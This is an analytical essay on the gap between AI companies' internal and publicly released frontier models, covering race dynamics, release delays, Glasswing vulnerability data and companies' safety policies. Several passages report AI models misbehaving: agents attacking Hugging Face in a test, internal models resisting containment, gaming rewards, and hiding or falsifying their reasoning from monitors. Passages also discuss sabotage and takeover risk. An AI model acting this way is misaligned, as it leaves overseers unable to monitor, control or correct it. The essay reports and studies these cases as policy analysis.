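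Whether a release raises or lowers the danger therefore depends partly on how decisive a lead in AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect leads to be more decisive when a new technology builds on an existing one and people understand how research effort turns into results. This fits frontier AI fairly well, since companies can forecast much of what a larger training run will achieve. But several companies sell strong models side by side, and none has won the market by being a few weeks ahead. AI-driven research could make a small lead more decisive if it helps the leader pull further ahead.

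In the basic version of their model, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When the loser's precautions matter too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. The second case applies to AI companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the attack would have been just as harmful if OpenAI had been in second place.

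These models describe a single contest, and nobody has fitted them to data on AI companies. They help show which facts matter, but the 42% chance of disaster in one example is not a forecast.

### The first Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in 2022 but delayed its release by about six months. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to "kick off a race". He believes the delay had commercial costs, because Anthropic might otherwise have matched ChatGPT's success.

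This shows that a company's leaders expected a release to cause a race and were willing to give something up to avoid starting one, but not that they were right. Amodei was answering a question about whether Anthropic's mission was just marketing, so he had reason to choose a flattering example. At best, the delay postponed the race until another company released a model.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and the next day Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot. Anthropic released Claude in March.

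The underlying technology had barely changed. ChatGPT used a model from the GPT-3.5 series, and OpenAI already sold access to closely related models. Google had presented LaMDA, the language model behind Bard, in 2021. But now anyone could talk to such a model in a web browser, and millions of people did, which gave Google reason to fear for its search business.

OpenAI also had a stronger model at the time, GPT-4, which it had finished training in August 2022 but did not release to the public until March 2023. The public race began with the weaker model, which supports the view that a model's release matters more than its existence. But GPT-4 affected the race before its release, because Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had access to it and used it for the new Bing, one of the fastest responses to ChatGPT.

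ChatGPT's release is stronger evidence that releases affect when competitors launch products than that they speed up research. Google and Anthropic already had models they could release, so ChatGPT's first effect was to narrow the gap between the models companies had and the ones they offered. Companies then spent more on new models, but they had been scaling up their training for years, and it is hard to say how much of the later growth ChatGPT caused.

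### Kimi K3 and the argument about regulation

The launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 drew a political reaction within a day. The model beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end web coding. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), the White House technology adviser David Sacks called the result concerning and argued against having federal agencies approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block models that failed independent safety tests.

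Sacks reacted to a visible success in one skill. Six days later, the British and American institutes published results showing that K3 was far behind in hacking. Moonshot had not yet published the weights when Sacks wrote, so the political effect came before most of the diffusion.

Axios notes that he had recommended the same policy for years, so K3's release gave him a new argument for his position but did not cause it. A release can get governments' attention without determining their response, and other officials drew a different conclusion from this one. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration accused Moonshot of copying Fable while continuing to support open-weight models in general.

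A model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had caused similar alarm in early 2025. The host of the Council on Foreign Relations event recalled a fair degree of panic in Washington and talk of a "Sputnik moment". Amodei thought people had misread the model's low cost, which was in line with how quickly AI had been getting cheaper. He was worried because a Chinese company could now match the engineering of the leading American ones.

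### Races follow beliefs

Sputnik supports the idea that visible success matters. Before the Soviet Union launched the satellite in October 1957, the US government knew about the program but had underestimated its progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the launch led President Eisenhower to give the American program higher priority. The United States launched its own satellite four months later.

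A race can also start over something that does not exist. In the same period, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up its own missiles in response. When Americans discovered the mistake in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States had produced more than 1,000 by 1965.

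Secrecy can prevent an arms race. South Africa assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990, but its secret program did not set off one with its rivals. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to the country, but nobody outside knew how far the program had come.

Race effects therefore depend on how capable competitors believe the strongest model is, which can be more or less capable than the strongest model that exists or the strongest one released. Competitors can react to a false rumor of a strong model, but not to a real one that stays secret. A release usually changes their beliefs because they can test the model themselves. A company can also show its strength by publishing a mathematical result, as OpenAI did in December 2026 when an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI's published loss figures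 gave competitors another clue, and a sudden wave of hiring can also be one.

Governments have already reacted to a model the public could not use. AISI writes that the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 prompted international warnings in April 2026. Mythos Preview was in limited release at the time. A rule that prevented only public releases would have let Anthropic announce the model and cause much the same alarm.

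Public release still adds commercial pressure that a rumor cannot, because customers can switch to the new model and competitors lose sales if they wait. Google could have ignored a report that OpenAI had a good chatbot more easily than it could ignore people using one. Withholding a model prevents this pressure even when rivals know that the model exists.

Releasing a model can also correct exaggerated beliefs about it. If a company hints that its secret model is far ahead, competitors may cut corners to match capabilities the model does not have. Once they can test it, they may find it weaker than they feared. This could reduce the pressure to cut corners, but it could also show them that they are close enough to win, which is the dangerous case in both mathematical models.

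### How capabilities spread without a new frontier model

Diffusion can also happen without a release. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that someone could steal an unreleased model's weights and release them to everyone. No such theft is publicly known, whereas Anthropic alone has reported well over 100 million exchanges with released models in distillation campaigns. On the evidence so far, diffusion happens mainly through access to released models, and theft is a serious but unrealized danger.

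A more common problem is that a new release can spread a capability without raising the released frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 did not raise the released frontier, because the public already had stronger models. But people could now run a model of that strength on their own machines, where no company could monitor them or cut them off.

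Price also matters. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2. On the shorter tasks that both Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro could solve every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. An attacker with a fixed budget could make almost 45 times as many attempts at those tasks with V4-Pro, even though it was no more capable on them.

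These older abilities are enough to do harm. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied the period after a Firefox security fix is published but before it reaches users, when an attacker can read the fix to learn where the weakness is. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, and a victim needed to click only once. Barry estimates that the same model is six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking.

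## What happens when release is delayed but training is not

If a developer delays releasing a model but keeps training stronger ones, outsiders can't misuse the delayed model in the meantime. But the developer's staff gain a growing lead over everyone else in the models they can use, and the eventual release is a larger jump in capability. Delaying release without slowing training can therefore shift risk from released models to the stronger ones that only the developer has.

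### A six-month freeze in numbers

Suppose the most capable model that exists scores 160 (E), the most capable released model scores 155 (R), and both scores rise by 20 points a year. The five-point gap is then a lag of three months. Now suppose all developers agree to a six-month freeze, either on releasing models or on training them.

| Policy | E after six months | R after six months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
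| No freeze | 170 | 165 | 5 |
| Freeze on release only | 170 | 155 | 15 |
| Freeze on training, with releases continuing | 160 | 160 | 0 |

Under the release freeze, the developers' frontier rises by 10 points while the public frontier stays flat. If developers release their best model the day the freeze ends, the public frontier jumps by 15 points, or nine months of ordinary progress. If they go back to their usual three-month lag, it still jumps by 10. Under the training freeze, developers release what they already have, so the public frontier reaches 160 after three months and both frontiers then stay there.

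A year after the start, E is 180 if developers froze only releases, the same as it would have been without a freeze. If they froze training, it is 170.

An overhang is progress that a developer has made but held back, and that can take effect suddenly when a limit ends. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that delaying deployment creates an overhang of capability. They consider an overhang harmful on balance only if the faster progress afterward outweighs the time gained beforehand. It may also do no harm if the limit lasts or ends gradually. In the example, developers could soften the jump by releasing a 160 model, then a 165 one and then a 170 one, but the public would wait even longer while E kept rising.

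The example's least realistic assumption is its fixed growth rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates one acceleration among public models to April 2024, when the best score began to rise almost twice as fast. METR found a more recent acceleration at Anthropic and attributes it mostly to AI's help with research, which would continue during a release freeze. At Anthropic's recent rate of 29 points a year, E would rise by 14.5 points during the freeze and the gap would reach 19.5. But the freeze could also slow progress, because the company would lose sales of new models and have less money for chips.

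The example also assumes that everyone obeys. If only the leader stops releasing, a rival with a model that scores 158 can raise the public frontier to 158 and take some of the leader's customers. A training freeze is just as vulnerable to rivals who ignore it, and researchers could keep finding better methods to use once it ended. The scores leave out safeguards and partner access, which can matter as much for risk as a few points of capability.

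Some current proposals resemble the training freeze. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64% of its computing power on improving capabilities and 19% on serving customers. Under the proposal, the company would cut capabilities work to 19% and raise customer use to 51%, while still earning money from its existing models. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI research by AI accelerates dramatically.

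### The case for a small gap

In *Beware delaying public deployment*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop, tentatively recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. The group thinks internal use is a more promising point than public release at which to prevent an AI takeover, because a model that does research can shape the aims of its successors. It also sees several drawbacks to the public having weaker models than developers use internally.

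One consequence of delaying release but not training is that people do not understand what is coming. In *AI 2027*, the group's fictional scenario, only the leading company and a few senior officials see AI research accelerate, while the public uses models that are months behind, which contributes to a weak response. Similarly, someone watching only public models during the release freeze above would see no progress for six months.

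Companies could inform people without releasing the model. Anthropic designed its September measurements for a public that cannot see inside AI companies, and governments reacted to Mythos Preview while it was still in limited release. But an announcement covers only what the company thought to measure and chose to publish, and users find out other things, including what a model is bad at.

Delaying release while training continues also concentrates power. If a few people control much better AI than everyone else has, they gain an advantage in business, politics and security. Westover and Sheffield (2026) make a similar point in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* When explaining why a limit on capabilities work should exempt some other uses of computing power, they write that outside access "spreads power and information about model capabilities".

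Public release only partly solves this problem. The company still has far more computing power than any customer, and it can cut customers off, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. Release narrows the difference in model quality, which probably helps organizations that can use a strong model immediately the most.

Delaying release also delays the public access that lets outside safety researchers study the newest model directly and use it to automate some of their own work. The Hugging Face investigators could do neither with OpenAI's unreleased model, although OpenAI could have given them access without a public release. According to the essay, selected researchers, policymakers and businesses could provide some of the benefits of a release, but its guess is that a limited release to a few partners misses most of them.

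Society, including its defenses against misuse, may adapt more easily to several small steps than to one big one. If public models improve gradually, people can discover each new kind of attack while it is still fairly weak.

### What the AI Futures Project concedes

The essay grants that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the near term, at least for the first models that carry a real risk of catastrophic misuse. It says the effect over the following one to five years is unclear, and that in the long term delay will probably do more harm than good. By then, the worst dangers may come from technologies that superhuman AI invents, so safety would depend on how well society handled the arrival of that AI.

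It also describes a version of delay that might be best against misuse for some years. Companies would keep public models far enough behind that no release advanced the frontier, and defenders would always have better tools than attackers. The group doubts that companies could keep this up, because it would cost them a lot of revenue. If they gave up, society would face a large jump in capability that it had not prepared for.

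The group also concedes that public models help rivals with their own research, but guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this. Delaying release reduces distillation but does nothing about theft. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that slowing development in the United States would address both, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and less to steal.

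Much of this depends on why release is delayed. The argument for a small gap between the most capable model that exists and the most capable one released is strongest when the danger comes from the model itself or the people who control it, and weakest when it comes from outsiders who could do something irreversible with only a few weeks of access to a capable model.

### Releasing a model before using it for research

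The essay suggests that companies reverse the usual order for models that can fully or almost fully automate AI research, releasing them to the public before using them for their own research. If a model would be unacceptably dangerous in either setting, perhaps the company should not train it at all, since it could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

The AI Futures Project later turned this into a possible regulation. Companies would have to wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finished training before using it for AI research. Nine months of progress in the example above is 15 points, so when E is 160, researchers could use only models up to 145, while their customers would have a 155 model. The group calls this a "negative internal-public gap".

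The rule would give outsiders six months to study each model before it could work on its successors. It would also slow the research loop and delay the point when a model can sabotage research or pass its own aims to the next model. However, auditors would have to decide which of a company's many uses of AI count as AI research. The group would ideally exempt testing, safety work and monitoring, but each exemption makes the rule easier to get around.

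One objection is that internal use helps a company check whether a model behaves as intended. The essay gives this some weight but favors starting in settings where less is at stake than in AI research. This order is reasonable for a model whose main danger is that it might corrupt its successor, but it is a bad way to introduce a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the public would be among its first users.

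### The case for waiting

People who favor delaying release can agree that internal models are dangerous and still want to wait, because releasing a model does not stop its developer from using it internally. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in February, its staff could have done the same research with it, and everyone else would also have had a powerful hacking tool.

Delaying a model's release can also make software permanently safer if defenders get to use the model a few months before attackers do. Both can use it to find flaws, but once defenders have fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, attackers cannot exploit it, even with an equally good model.

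Anthropic estimated that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can update. Patching a flaw and giving users time to update therefore typically takes about eight and a half weeks, just under the nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. The head start lasted longer in hacking, because Fable 5 blocked security work that could help attackers as well as defenders, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

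A delay also limits how many people can misuse a model. About 50 partners had access to Mythos Preview at first. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, each of which had to meet security requirements. A company that waits can still release its model later, but nobody can undo the harm from releasing it too early.

The head start helps less against threats that defenders cannot patch, such as a new biological virus. The AI Futures Project expects biology to favor attackers more than hacking does, but it notes that a model's refusal of dangerous requests harms defenders less in biology than in hacking. For biology, the extra time may therefore be most useful for building better safeguards.

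Delaying release could also be a first step toward delaying internal use or development, which the AI Futures Project considers very possible. It asks people who support delay for this reason to admit it, at least to themselves. Some evidence supports the idea. The group thinks the government's restrictions on Fable may have delayed internal use as well as public access, and by August more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. But nothing shows that withholding Mythos Preview led to the letter, and withholding the model did not stop Anthropic from advancing. By August the company had an internal model that scored 5.9 points above Fable 5.

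### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing, the partner program for Mythos Preview, is the best available test of whether a head start helps. When the project launched, Anthropic warned that hacking abilities like the model's would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely.

Companies that maintain their own code used the time well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May 22, states that the partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. These repairs mattered because Mythos Preview had been very good at attacking Firefox in Anthropic's tests.

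Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself and keeps a public count of the results. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the figures for reports and patches on May 22 in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on November 2.

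| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share of reported flaws rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of reports without a known patch tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. At that rate, they would have fixed roughly 100 more flaws in another month of delay.

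Some reports of unpatched flaws may be wrong. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without that check. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received from Anthropic. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor ones.

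VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. The security company counted only 217 fixes, just 15 of them new since September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's claims against Anthropic's data and found that Anthropic's ledger marks 217 findings as "fixed", while maintainers have released patches for 629, whether or not they replied to the report. The higher figure is the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also points out that outsiders cannot see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products, and that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

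VulnCheck also tracked 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. It takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But attacks would also be rare if defenders had repaired the flaws in time, or if attackers did not yet have a comparable model.

The figures on duplicates are more worrying. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to 1,670. VulnCheck had expected this, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to discover the same flaw. The other finder may well have been a defender in these cases, but in June VulnCheck had asked how many of the waiting flaws attackers would find and use before Anthropic got to them.

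Keeping the details of a flaw secret until users have updated also protects them less than it used to. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument for this, and GLM-5.3's attacks on newly patched versions of Firefox support it.

Anthropic's results also suggest that withholding the strongest model was only part of what helped. In May it introduced a tool that let business customers scan and repair their code with Opus 4.7, a weaker model available to the public. In three weeks, customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers were then known to have patched through Anthropic's program. The comparison is uneven because businesses were repairing their own code and had staff to do it. Still, it supports the AI Futures Project's point that broad access brings in more defenders.

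Defenders clearly gained something from the head start, but in open-source software a shortage of people to check and repair flaws limited the benefit. Anthropic acknowledged this in May, after some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Money and staff for maintainers might have helped more than extra weeks of secrecy. In August the company announced a fund of $35 million in credits for securing open-source software and began giving more defenders the results of Mythos 5's work without access to the model itself. For example, a customer can receive a list of suggested patches but cannot ask the model to build an attack. This lets more people get some of the benefits of a strong model without having to wait for a full release.

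It is harder to judge how much of the delay Anthropic needed for safeguards. On June 2 it wrote that it had not yet developed strong enough safeguards, but it released Fable 5 a week later. In the June 2 announcement, it also said it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If that forecast is right, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027, whatever Anthropic did with its own model.

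### Models that staff do not think they can release

By November, some people inside the companies were considering much longer delays. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their newest internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

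The worries were about control as well as misuse. According to the sources, the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. More capable models are also better at cheating to earn rewards. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to catch this, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

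Mills's sources also called the unreleased models "far more powerful" than the public ones. Anthropic's figures from December suggest a smaller gap, since its best internal model in use was only three to four months ahead of Fable 5.2. The sources may have had particular skills in mind, such as mathematics, where an unreleased version of Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. They may also have known of a model that Anthropic did not include in its figures. Because the sources were anonymous, outsiders cannot check how typical their views were.

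One option under discussion was to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use, in effect a release freeze with no end date. If developers kept training at the pace in the earlier example, the gap would grow from 5 points to 45 in two years, and the public would be more than two years behind.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. The company said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

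Anthropic's reply is right about the risks that Mills's sources describe. Keeping a model internal removes most of the danger that customers would use it to attack hospitals. But if the worry is that the model deceives the people monitoring it, the company that builds its successor would still be using it. A company that withholds a model for that reason should also restrict its own use of it.

Some people hope to keep the strongest models inside AI companies and let outsiders benefit through specialized products for business, science and mathematics. This resembles how Anthropic now offers Mythos 5 to many defenders. The proposal would restrict customers but not the companies' own staff.

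## Which frontier existing promises, company policies and laws refer to

Most rules on AI developers in late 2026 compare a new model with a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, rather than with the strongest model in existence or the strongest one released. A few clauses depend on rivals' models, whether built (Anthropic's policy) or released (OpenAI's 2025 framework). The best-known supposed promise about the frontier itself may never have been made.

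### What Moskovitz thought Anthropic had promised

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and advertised the largest version, Claude 3 Opus, as better than competing models on most common benchmarks. This surprised some people who followed the company and believed it had promised not to release such a model. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had understood from Amodei that the company would not "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch".

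The writer Gwern Branwen recalled a more detailed version from a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. Anthropic would invest heavily in models at or beyond the frontier and do safety research on them. It would give outsiders access only to its second-best models, and catch up only after another company had released a better one. Gwern thought the first two public versions of Claude fitted this policy, since Claude 2 was still much weaker than GPT-4. Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 fits it too.

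Evan Hubinger, who joined Anthropic as a researcher in 2023, replied that he had tried to understand the company's strategy before joining and had never got this impression. He remembered a vaguer approach, in which Anthropic thought carefully about when to release models and advanced capabilities for the sake of safety work. He thought the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 had since made the strategy more explicit. He had heard the rumor only once before Claude 3 and believed it was an honest miscommunication that spread as people repeated it. Other employees told a critic that not pushing the frontier might once have been a priority in practice, but was never an explicit commitment.

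Critics complained that if Amodei made a commitment, Anthropic abandoned it without telling the people who relied on it. Even if he made none, they said, the company benefited from seeming more cautious than it was while it was raising large sums of money. One critic argued that even accidentally misleading a major backer would be bad enough, given what the company was building. Another expected the same problem with the Responsible Scaling Policy, because readers would expect a pause in situations where Anthropic's leaders had kept the right to decide that their safeguards were sufficient.

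Anthropic never published such a promise, so the evidence is mainly what two people remember of private conversations. Their accounts are similar enough that Amodei probably said something like it, but they don't establish whether he was describing a plan or committing the company to it. Hubinger's recollection is weak evidence on this point because he had not yet joined Anthropic when Gwern and Amodei talked.

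It is also unclear whether Claude 3 would have broken the promise. Anthropic compared Opus's scores with those OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier, and a newer version of GPT-4 had done better on some of the tests. One of the critics accepted that the launch had not meaningfully advanced the frontier, if it had advanced it at all.

### What "with a launch" allows

Moskovitz's phrase restricts only launches, and on Gwern's account the standard of comparison is the best model another company has already released. Under that wording, Anthropic could train a model of any strength and use it for its own research.

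Applied to 2026, the promise would have allowed Anthropic to train Mythos Preview, give it to staff for six weeks and announce it publicly. Giving about 50 partners access is a borderline case, because people disagree about whether that counts as a launch. The November release of Fable 5.2 is harder to reconcile with the promise, because Fable 5.2 was then the top-ranked public model. Anthropic could still have argued that the advance was not "meaningful", since there is no agreement on how large an advance must be to count as meaningful.

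The promise makes most sense if the main danger is that releasing a model provokes rivals or gives them something to copy. Even then, it lasts only until someone else releases a stronger model, which the company is then free to match.

Anthropic now openly accepts being in the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that a leading company has more power to pull others toward safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top", though he acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. A footnote adds that the strategy still works, but less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead, which is compatible with the course Moskovitz and Gwern thought Anthropic had chosen. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but he does not promise that it will stay behind any other company.

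### Anthropic's steps of November 2026

The same essay contains a newer promise about internal use. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls the wait experimental and a small first step toward a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

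Which models have to wait depends on how the frontier is defined. Suppose Anthropic trains a model that scores 183 on its index, above Fable 5.2 (179.4) but below the internal model its staff already had in November (186.3). The new model has to wait if the frontier is the best public model, but not if the frontier is the best model Anthropic has. If the frontier is the best model anyone has, Anthropic cannot be sure how capable that model is, because it does not know what unreleased models its rivals have.

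Comparing the model with Anthropic's most capable one suits the purpose of the waiting period, since a weaker model normally adds little to research that a stronger one is already doing. But general capability doesn't always reflect research ability. The unreleased Model 2 was much better at research work than its index score implied, and a similar model could score slightly below the company's best, avoid the waiting period and still speed up research.

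The 14-day wait is short compared with the head start it limits. At Anthropic's recent pace, 14 days of progress adds about 1.1 points, while the company's best internal model was 6.9 points ahead of its best public one in December. The AI Futures Project had suggested a wait of perhaps nine months, about 20 times as long.

Anthropic also acted at the two other stages. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. Lotz reports that the delay was a precaution and did not follow a security incident. Six weeks correspond to about 3.3 points, and Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Meanwhile, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the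 release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). If the release pause lasts longer than the training delay, the gap between internal and public models will grow.

### How Anthropic's policy refers to rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. The policy also set conditions for keeping a model's weights. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic could "deploy or store" a model if it was far enough from the next danger threshold or already had the stronger protections.

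Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on December 2. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own because, if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

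An appendix adds three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
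- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. It will delay its own work until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If the safeguard is a significant improvement and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

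The first commitment uses the strongest model that exists or will soon exist as its standard, including any model a rival keeps secret. This is sensible for a danger that comes from internal research. But it makes the duty to delay very hard to trigger, because Anthropic needs clear evidence about what its competitors do not have. If it knows nothing about their unreleased models, the duty does not apply.

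In late 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated research but did not name the model that met it. Even if the announcement satisfies the first half of the condition, the second half is almost certainly unmet, because OpenAI had its own unreleased model. Within a month, OpenAI published a mathematical breakthrough by an internal model.

The second commitment does not apply if even one relevant competitor cannot make a strong safety argument. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in one of these situations, and says it may also pause in other circumstances.

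Competitors can also affect Anthropic's decisions through what the policy calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds relatively little danger because other companies' models pose unavoidable risks anyway. If Anthropic relies on this argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must compare its current and future models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide, but if the argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

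The argument is easier to make when Anthropic believes its rivals are more capable. If it believes a competitor has an equally strong secret model with poor safeguards, its own model appears to add less risk. An exaggerated rumor could therefore make Anthropic less restrained, much as exaggerated beliefs about rivals can speed up a race.

Anthropic's reporting rules use a different baseline, the risks it has already described to the public. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report covering all its public models, any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier reports described. Between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than all the models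 it has publicly analyzed. A secret model therefore does not raise the baseline until Anthropic has written about it publicly.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. But GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also notes that the new risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

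### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), has two main thresholds. A model at the "High" level needs strong safeguards before deployment and suitable security during development. At the "Critical" level, where a model could create an entirely new kind of severe threat, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it never intends to deploy the model.

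In November 2026, OpenAI added a rule that a model must be reviewed before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before it is released.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have risk thresholds that don't depend on how good other companies' models are. For biological weapons, OpenAI considers how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses a world without generative AI as its baseline for harm, and Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 as its baseline for novel weapons. If a company instead measured how much its model added to the best public one, each stronger model a competitor released would make its own appear less dangerous.

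Under the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

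Because OpenAI's clause applies when another developer "releases" a model, a competitor's secret model would not activate it, though the same model could end the duty to delay under Anthropic's policy. An open-weight model with weak safeguards could activate OpenAI's clause but would have little effect on Anthropic's first two commitments unless its developer was close to automating AI research. One advantage of OpenAI's clause is that outsiders can check whether a model has been released. The clause also suits the risk of misuse, because an attacker refused by one company's model can switch to another's.

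Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. Its September 2025 update extended safety reviews beyond external launches to large-scale internal use of models highly capable at AI research. The company has also written that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones, a condition based on rivals' precautions rather than their models' capabilities.

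In December 2025, METR examined the published policies of 12 companies. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and six had both. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for deployment but not development, so a dangerous result could stop a release while training continued. METR's counts don't cover whether companies have obeyed their conditions. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

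### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a frontier model mainly by the computing used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold does not change as the best public or secret models improve, so it is easier to apply than a comparison with rivals, but a company with better methods can build a leading model with less computing.

Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework that covers the risks of internal use, such as a model evading oversight. Developers must review their risk assessments before deploying a model or using it "extensively" inside the company. New York also requires them to register before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, and to renew the registration every two years.

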